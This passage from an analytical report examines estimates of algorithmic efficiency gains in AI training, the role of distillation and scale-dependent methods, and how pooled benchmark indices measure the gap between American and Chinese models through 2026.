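| Method | Measure of capability | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended scaling law, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.7× | 28 months |
| Fitted model with Llama slopes | Score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 15 months |
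| Direct check | Score from 38 benchmarks | 10× | 12 months |
| Lines at each threshold, median | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× | 10 months |
| Lines at each threshold, weighted average | Average of ten benchmarks | 57× | 7 months |

These differences matter when judging a company like DeepSeek, which came close to o1 within months using perhaps a tenth of the compute. That would be extraordinary if algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, and still fast at the highest estimated rate, but the estimate of o1's compute is too rough to conclude much from the difference.

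The top row differs from the others partly because it covers only pre-training. Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics questions. Most compute estimates leave out the post-training that produced this gain, so the gain appears to have required no extra compute. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data. That was probably true of 2024 models but is a poor assumption for the newest ones.

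Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs more to run than the larger model it beat, because its price per token is similar and it writes many more tokens. An analyst who looks only at training compute misses this extra cost and records a pure gain. Scher defends leaving it out, arguing that answering a question is usually cheap in absolute terms. That is reasonable when estimating who will be able to build a dangerous model, but less so when assessing a country short of chips, which has to use them for both training and answering.

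Post-training can't explain the whole difference, though. Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that includes some post-training gains and is still threefold a year, with a range of 2 to 40. The studies also cover different periods and models. A line through the models that used the least compute to reach each score mostly follows small, recent models, while the scaling-law study averages over a decade of large and small ones. If a method helps large training runs more than small ones, there is no single rate of progress for these studies to measure.

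Some of the apparent agreement is also misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets the scaling-law result beside two similar figures: a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year from *Price of Progress*. The threefold estimate is based on the falling price of running models, not the compute needed to train them, so it adds little support to the 2.7.

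Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms, with post-training included, become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design could account for so much, since the two designs are not that different. It attributes the gain to better data and a few methods whose benefits grow with scale. Better data includes text written by other models, so the estimate includes gains from distillation.

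### Distillation inside the catch-up rate

Suppose one company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, another company trains a smaller model on the first one's outputs and matches its performance using 10²⁴ FLOP. A catch-up estimate counts the whole tenfold fall in training compute as algorithmic progress. But if the second company would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without those outputs, its methods account for only a factor of two. The other factor of five depends on the larger model having been trained first.

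Distillation should affect the frontier rate less. Epoch AI points out that a developer that has trained models only up to 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reach the same capability with less compute, but not to reach a higher capability with 10²⁵ FLOP. Still, some frontier models may be partly distilled. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

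Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to remove distilled models from their main estimate. According to Scher, their appendix gives similar results when those models are included.

This test is too weak to show that distillation hardly matters. Scher notes that the main difficulty is stated in the appendix: developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Some of the models that remained after the exclusion were therefore probably distilled too. The main estimate also tracks the most capable models, where distillation has the least effect, rather than the small, efficient ones that set the catch-up rate. And with a range of 1 to 50, the effect of distillation would be hard to see even if it doubled the rate.

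Distillation could also distort the estimate through k. If Meta had trained the smaller models in a Llama family on the outputs of the largest, the smaller models would score too well for their compute. The line through the family would be flatter, k would be lower and the estimated rate of progress would be higher. Llama 3.1 does have a low slope, but Ho, Denain and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Meta didn't distil the smaller models, and they can't explain the slope.

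Scher, by contrast, deliberately keeps distilled models in his data and calls excluding them unprincipled. He wants to know how soon others can cheaply reproduce a capability, and developers will normally use whatever existing models help. He acknowledges that this depends on access, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Including distilled models is right for his question, but his rate then applies to a world where developers can learn from stronger models, so it can't be used to predict how fast China would catch up if American companies managed to block such use.

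Nobody has yet measured a catch-up rate that excludes the effect of distillation. The older scaling-law estimate comes closest, because it is based on text prediction and mostly covers models from before developers trained on each other's chatbots, but it also leaves out post-training. The gap between 2.7 and 16 therefore includes the effects of reasoning training, tuning to benchmarks and everything else that changed after 2023, so it can't be used as a measure of distillation.

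The catch-up rate is a poor test of whether a Chinese company distilled an American model, because other distilled models helped to set the trend used for comparison. If the company's efficiency improves sixteenfold a year, matching Scher's median, an analyst can say that this progress is normal, but not that the company made it without distillation.

### Faster progress in 2026

All these estimates rely on models released by 2025, and there is good evidence that progress has sped up since. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its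 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That leaves better methods and data, where progress must have more than doubled in pace for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that methods and data are improving at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times the earlier rate.

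Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing fourfold a year, so that effective compute grew sixteenfold. For scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 256-fold (16 × 16) a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 64-fold. Since 64 is 4 × 4 × 4, that is three times the earlier growth rate on a logarithmic scale. These inputs are only illustrative, because METR's public figures compare two speeds and don't give an efficiency gain in units of compute.

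METR guesses that AI doing research work accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Outsiders can't check the guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

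The doubling may also be specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is an error.

Progress probably also accelerated earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability began rising 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, although their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the speed-up it found at Anthropic would be in addition to most of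 this earlier one. A rate averaged over 2012 to 2023 is therefore probably too low for a leading American developer today.

METR's result covers one leading company's progress at the frontier and gives no catch-up rate for China or anyone else, but it is relevant to how far ahead the leader is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its unreleased models rule this out. Comparing only released American and Chinese models understates the American lead because it omits these stronger unreleased models.

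## What controlled training runs show about efficiency and scale

Researchers can rarely tell from records of past models how much a single improvement helped, because developers usually change many things between one model and the next. To measure its effect, researchers train one model with the improvement and one without it, keep everything else the same, and repeat the comparison at several compute budgets. They then choose a level of loss and divide the compute needed to reach it without the improvement by the compute needed with it. The result is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. When researchers start from a modern model and remove an improvement, the experiment is called an ablation.

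They need several budgets because a gain measured at one may not hold at another. In this invented example, an old method needs a hundred times more compute for each step down in loss:

| Loss to reach | Old method | New method, constant gain | New method, growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁹ (2×) | 5 × 10¹⁹ (2×) |
| Medium | 10²² FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ (2×) | 2.5 × 10²¹ (4×) |
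| Low | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ (2×) | 1.25 × 10²³ (8×) |

An experiment at 10²⁰ FLOP couldn't distinguish the two new methods. Researchers call a gain scale-independent if it stays constant as compute grows, and scale-dependent if it changes. Estimates from past models mostly assume that gains are scale-independent. Ho, Denain and colleagues made this assumption because they had too little data to test it, and they noted that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

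### Two changes account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had calculated from past models. They changed one component at a time in a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer rather than after it. Replacing an older optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, with the now standard AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and changing the schedule for the size of the optimiser's adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

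Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. For four of the changes, the product was 3.55-fold, but a transformer with all four reversed was only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T. For the same reason, multiplying the published gains from a company's separate innovations would probably overstate the company's efficiency.

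They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One was a modern transformer, one was a "retro" transformer without the four newer components, and one was an LSTM, a type of network from before the transformer that reads text one token at a time. For each family they fitted a curve:

L − L₀ = a × C^(−α)

A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. The modern and retro transformers had almost the same α, 0.093 and 0.089, so the benefit of the newer components looks roughly independent of scale. The LSTM's α was only 0.067, so the transformer's advantage widens with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

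Gundlach and colleagues also used published scaling laws, rather than new training runs, to calculate the efficiency gain from the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. By their formula, switching from the older rule improves compute efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The gain grows because the older rule's balance gets further from optimal as the compute budget increases.

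They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only 20-fold.

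The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. On these curves, a 2023 transformer matches an LSTM trained on about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments. Epoch AI objects that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still accounted for most of the total, so that finding is more certain than the total itself. However, better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with transformers.

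### Some gains shrink with scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. From published results, it classifies the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20- to 50-fold, and rotary position encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7-fold each.

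They then tested several improvements on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at two sizes:

| Improvement | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

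FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory. It saved almost no operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Such improvements raise utilisation rather than algorithmic efficiency, so they don't count towards effective compute. They are still valuable to a country short of chips.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip restrictions can't prevent all progress, because the compute-independent improvements gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold even in small models. But that gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with calling the improvements "compute-independent".

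The evidence for the compute-dependent group is also weak. In the larger model, both kinds of attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Under the paper's definition, that should give a gain of at least one, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. The runs were also only about a twelfth of the length nanoGPT normally needs.

The gain from replacing AdamW with another optimiser also shrank as models grew. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. The best were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times in the largest. Many papers had claimed twofold gains, mostly because they compared a new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe, tuning a single AdamW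 setting doubled its speed.

Moonshot was among those that claimed a twofold gain from an optimiser called Muon, and it trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon. If the trend that Wen and colleagues found continues in larger models, Muon saved Moonshot much less compute than the company's paper suggested.

### Data, expert networks and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Here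 too, the gains did not multiply. Patel and Han estimate a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold.

They suspect that gains from better data are smaller in large models. A small model can't learn from much text, so it benefits from careful selection. A large model needs more text than the best sources contain, so its developer has to repeat good text or accept worse. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this effect with captioned images. Keeping only the best tenth of the data helped at small compute budgets and hurt at large ones, where the model saw each example dozens of times.

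The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, reports the same tendency in text. Reflection sorted English web pages into twenty tiers of quality. Its smallest test models did best when trained on the top three tiers, and its largest did best on the top six. Reflection therefore kept the top nine for the final model, which uses 23 billion parameters per token. Good filtering was still valuable, as Reflection's quality classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as a well-known public one.

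Reflection tests every proposed change on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, and found little signal in those using fewer than 0.5 billion parameters per token. This is a serious problem for the other experiments, because the models trained by Gundlach, Sanderson and their colleagues were all far smaller, and Patel and Han's largest budget would train a model of about 0.3 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

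The evidence is better for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Most leading Chinese open-weight models use this design. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, from earlier literature, that it gives a constant twofold efficiency gain over a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain that grows with compute. Their team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models, compared designs at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and used the results to predict a gain of over sevenfold at 10²² FLOP.

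Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters that had used about seven times the compute. Their fitted formula implies that this design's efficiency gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. The size of this effect remains uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP, while *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly shift the scaling curve without making it steeper.

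Forethought found no study of reinforcement learning that measures how the gain changes with compute. It expects the gain to grow with scale, partly because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes. This is the most important gap in the experimental evidence, because so much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

### The same method can be worth more to one country

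Suppose a trailing laboratory trains a transformer on 10¹⁶ FLOP and a leading one trains a transformer on 10¹⁷ FLOP, using identical methods and data. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern transformer and the LSTM show how much compute an LSTM would need to match each model. With the LSTM as the reference method, algorithmic efficiency is

A ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.39

where the exponent comes from the ratio of the two slopes (0.093/0.067 − 1).

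| | Trailing laboratory | Leading laboratory | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10× |
| Efficiency, transformer as reference | 1 | 1 | none |
| Efficiency, LSTM as reference | 15 | 37 | 2.4× |
| Effective compute, LSTM as reference | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 24× |

The trailing laboratory's relative efficiency is only 0.4 when the LSTM is the reference, and an analyst might conclude that its researchers use worse methods. The difference disappears when the transformer is the reference, yet both calculations are correct. A single figure for a country's algorithmic efficiency therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the reference method and the amount of compute.

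The choice of reference also affects the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, assuming the constant twofold gain. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against dense transformers.

Analysts can limit the problem by choosing a recent reference method and a budget close to those of the models they compare. If gains over that reference rise by only a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, as in the Ant Group experiments, a tenfold gap in training compute becomes about a 12.6-fold gap in effective compute, rather than a 24-fold gap.

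Scale also affects how much the leader gains by copying a trailing country's invention. In the earlier example, a trailing laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute cut the leader's advantage to 3.3-fold with a method three times as efficient. If the leader adopts the method and also gains threefold, its advantage returns to tenfold. If the leader's gain is a quarter larger because of its scale, its advantage grows to 12.6-fold, and the trailing laboratory ends up further behind than if it had kept the old method.

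Other methods may help the trailing side more. If the invention were worth only twofold at the leader's scale, the leader's advantage after copying would be 6.7-fold. The trailing laboratory would then have a relative efficiency of 1.5 even though both used the same method, an exception to the rule that copying alone can't push relative efficiency above one. Strict data filtering and new optimisers might work this way, so a trailing country's high efficiency could partly reflect the small size of its training runs.

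Researchers in a country with little compute may also find it harder to invent methods that work best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments, so those who can't run larger ones may discard them.

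## Measuring the gap with pooled benchmark scores

Inferring a country's efficiency requires a measure of capability as well as a count of compute. No single benchmark works for long. Developers choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test can't separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by pooling many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one scale.

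### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose Anna gets 70% on one exam and Ben gets 70% on another. If the students who sat both exams did much worse on Ben's, then Ben is probably the stronger student. The ECI treats models as students and benchmarks as exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score to expect from a model on a benchmark:

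expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, so the formula predicts a score of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.97)), or 72%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ECI is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful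 over a wider range.

A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original version by Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but enough models had taken the same benchmarks to link the whole set. The fit uses no information about release dates, compute or developers, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

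The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change its result. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

In late 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian method, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability. Bogaart and colleagues report, for example, a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch changed scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

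The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues state that this isn't strictly true and that they assumed it for simplicity. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, three models with an ECI of 138.6 scored 40%, 64% and 73% on a test of competition mathematics. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If one country's developers specialise in skills that few benchmarks cover, the index will underrate their models.

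### Turning points into months

People usually want to know how far behind a country is in time. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure this. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the trailing side's current capability, which is mostly a matter of record. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the trailing side will take to reach the leader's current capability.

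Even the backward-looking gap requires a rule, because a new model almost never has the same score as an old one. The analyst can count from the release of the leader's next-better model, which gives a shorter gap, or from its next-worse model, which gives a longer one. Interpolating between the two gives a figure in the middle. Another option is to fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This reduces the effect of when models happened to be released, but hides sudden changes.

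Epoch AI measures the gap between the United States and China by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months.

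Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models shows how much the rule matters. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was eight points behind the best closed one on average, and Epoch AI gives the gap as four months. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also eight points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, eight points take

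8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index many times. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When it required the open model to have the higher central score, the gap grew to six months. The lenient test is a reasonable way to find when the leader was last not clearly better, but noisier scores make the gap look smaller.

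This estimate is close to a comparison of the two countries, because nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the best American models are closed. This was less true in earlier years. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 in July 2024, when the best Chinese model had 125.3. That may help explain why Epoch AI found an average gap of only three months between open and closed models for January 2023 to October 2025.

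A gap of a given number of months also represents a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. Models without reasoning improved by about six points a year, so seven months at that rate amounted to 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, seven months amounts to about eight points. Chinese models could therefore stay seven months behind while falling further behind in capability.

### The gap in 2026

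The gap between the two countries averaged about six months from January to August 2026 and ranged from about four to eight months, according to Epoch AI's daily rule, applied to the scores it published in September. This average is slightly lower than in earlier years, but the difference is too small to show a clear trend and could come from errors in the index.

The gap grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model, and a new Chinese model can cut it by months at once. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and China was seven months behind. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it was back to almost six months. A gap measured on the day of a big Chinese release will therefore nearly always be smaller than the average gap.

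The same data can be used to measure the forward-looking gap after the fact, as the time China took to match past American records. Ten American models set records between September 2024 and February 2026, and a Chinese model matched each one 6.5 months later on average. The shortest lag was just under four months, for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest was over nine months, for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, was still ahead of every Chinese model on 1 September.

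The American frontier has since advanced considerably. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the top of the expected range. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of it.

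Kimi K3 has the highest score of any Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data, at 157.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2. If K3 had still been the best Chinese model on 9 November, the gap would have been 17 points and the backward-looking gap would have been eight months. These are upper limits, because the September data don't include newer models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3.

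A gap of 17 points takes 14 months to cover at the trend rate, so the two ways of measuring now differ by half a year. Most of the difference comes from Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. The backward-looking gap depends only on when American models passed K3's level, so it would have been eight months whether Fable 5.2 scored 165 or 174. A large jump by the leading model affects only the gap in points and the forecasts of when China will catch up.

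Much less is known about other countries. The best French score in the September data is 142.5, for Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026. That is about the level of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, so France was 13 to 16 months behind the United States, depending on the rule, and well behind China. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, when GPT-4 had 126. Google DeepMind's models would put Britain at or near the frontier if analysts counted them as British. The data contain no scored models from South Korea, Japan or Canada.

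### The case of Kimi K3

In the arguments over Kimi K3, the same model appears either level with the frontier or half a year behind it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited K3's wins over Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, a site that ranks models by their results against each other. In April, the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier.

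scaling01 worked through several measures within days of the release:

| Measure | Rule | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks | Count of wins | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 months behind |
| ECI, preliminary | Nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
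| ECI, preliminary | Trend lines | 6.1 months behind |

Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks itself. Twelve tested vision and 12 tested how well a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. The list had no long-document tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs itself, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 concludes that K3 is comparable to the best American models at programming, but that the list can't support a claim about general capability.

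The Artificial Analysis index is independent of Moonshot, but agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of its weight. K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score fell between those of Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, which gives the gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

K3 had no official ECI at first. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from benchmark results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot, so the score was independent of Moonshot's overall claims but not of its benchmark results. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3. That is still between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the estimated gap remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. Interpolating with the later score gives 4.9 months.

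The two indices agree more closely than their gaps in months suggest. On the ECI too, K3 is almost level with Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7. The ECI gap is longer because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed that level in March. OpenAI's Pro models use much more computing on each answer than its standard ones. Without them, the first American model clearly above K3 would be the standard GPT-5.5, from April, and the gap would be 2.8 months. Including the Pro models makes sense for measuring what American companies could do at any price, but the shorter gap is fairer for comparing ordinary products.

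Statistical error matters just as much. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the American scores held fixed, the lower end would put K3 seven to eight months behind, and the upper end would put it about three to four months behind. Five months is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the data aren't precise enough to rule out four or six.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected partners on 7 April. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converted that score to an ECI of about 161. The trend for all Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after that release, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu AI reach it in late December 2026, nearly nine months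 after the release.

These forward-looking figures count from April. Counted from K3's release in July, the wait would be five to eight months, which is much closer to the backward-looking gap. Both counts are legitimate, but comparing 11 months with five exaggerates the difference between the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps.

The forecasts also depend on the choice of index. The Chinese trend overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but scaling01 found no crossing on the ECI. Trends for individual companies are based on only a few models each, so a single model can change them substantially. Anthropic's trend is 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and 18 without it.

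### Why a gap of 3% says little about time

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

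A reader might take 3% to mean that China is almost level. But percentages on a test with a maximum score shrink as models approach the maximum. The ECI formula shows by how much. Take two models eight points apart, or about seven months at the present rate, and have both take ARC-AGI:

| ECI of the two models | Expected scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 141.4 and 149.4 | 30% and 70% | 40 percentage points |
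| 160 and 168 | 96% and 99% | under 4 percentage points |

The trailing model is equally far behind in both rows. An average over several benchmarks behaves similarly if many of its tests have become easy, so part of a falling percentage may come from the tests. Publishers can slow this by adding harder tests, but the percentage may then jump even if the models haven't changed.

Percentages have a different problem on scales without a natural zero, such as chess ratings or the ECI, because they depend on where zero is set. K3's ECI is 3% below that of Fable 5, the best American model at the time. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to zero and GPT-5 to 20, the scale would be just as valid, but K3 would be 16% below. The gap is five points on either scale, or a little over four months of progress.

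Bloomberg Intelligence's figures don't always move with the ECI. ChinaTechNews links the fall to 6% in June to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, but that model didn't narrow the gap on the ECI, where it scored slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May. A fall from 6% to 3% also doesn't mean that China halved its delay. Some verbal estimates are hard to reconcile with the ECI too. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months behind afterwards. On the ECI, the gap stayed between four and 14 months from 2023 to September 2026.

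### Biases in the estimates

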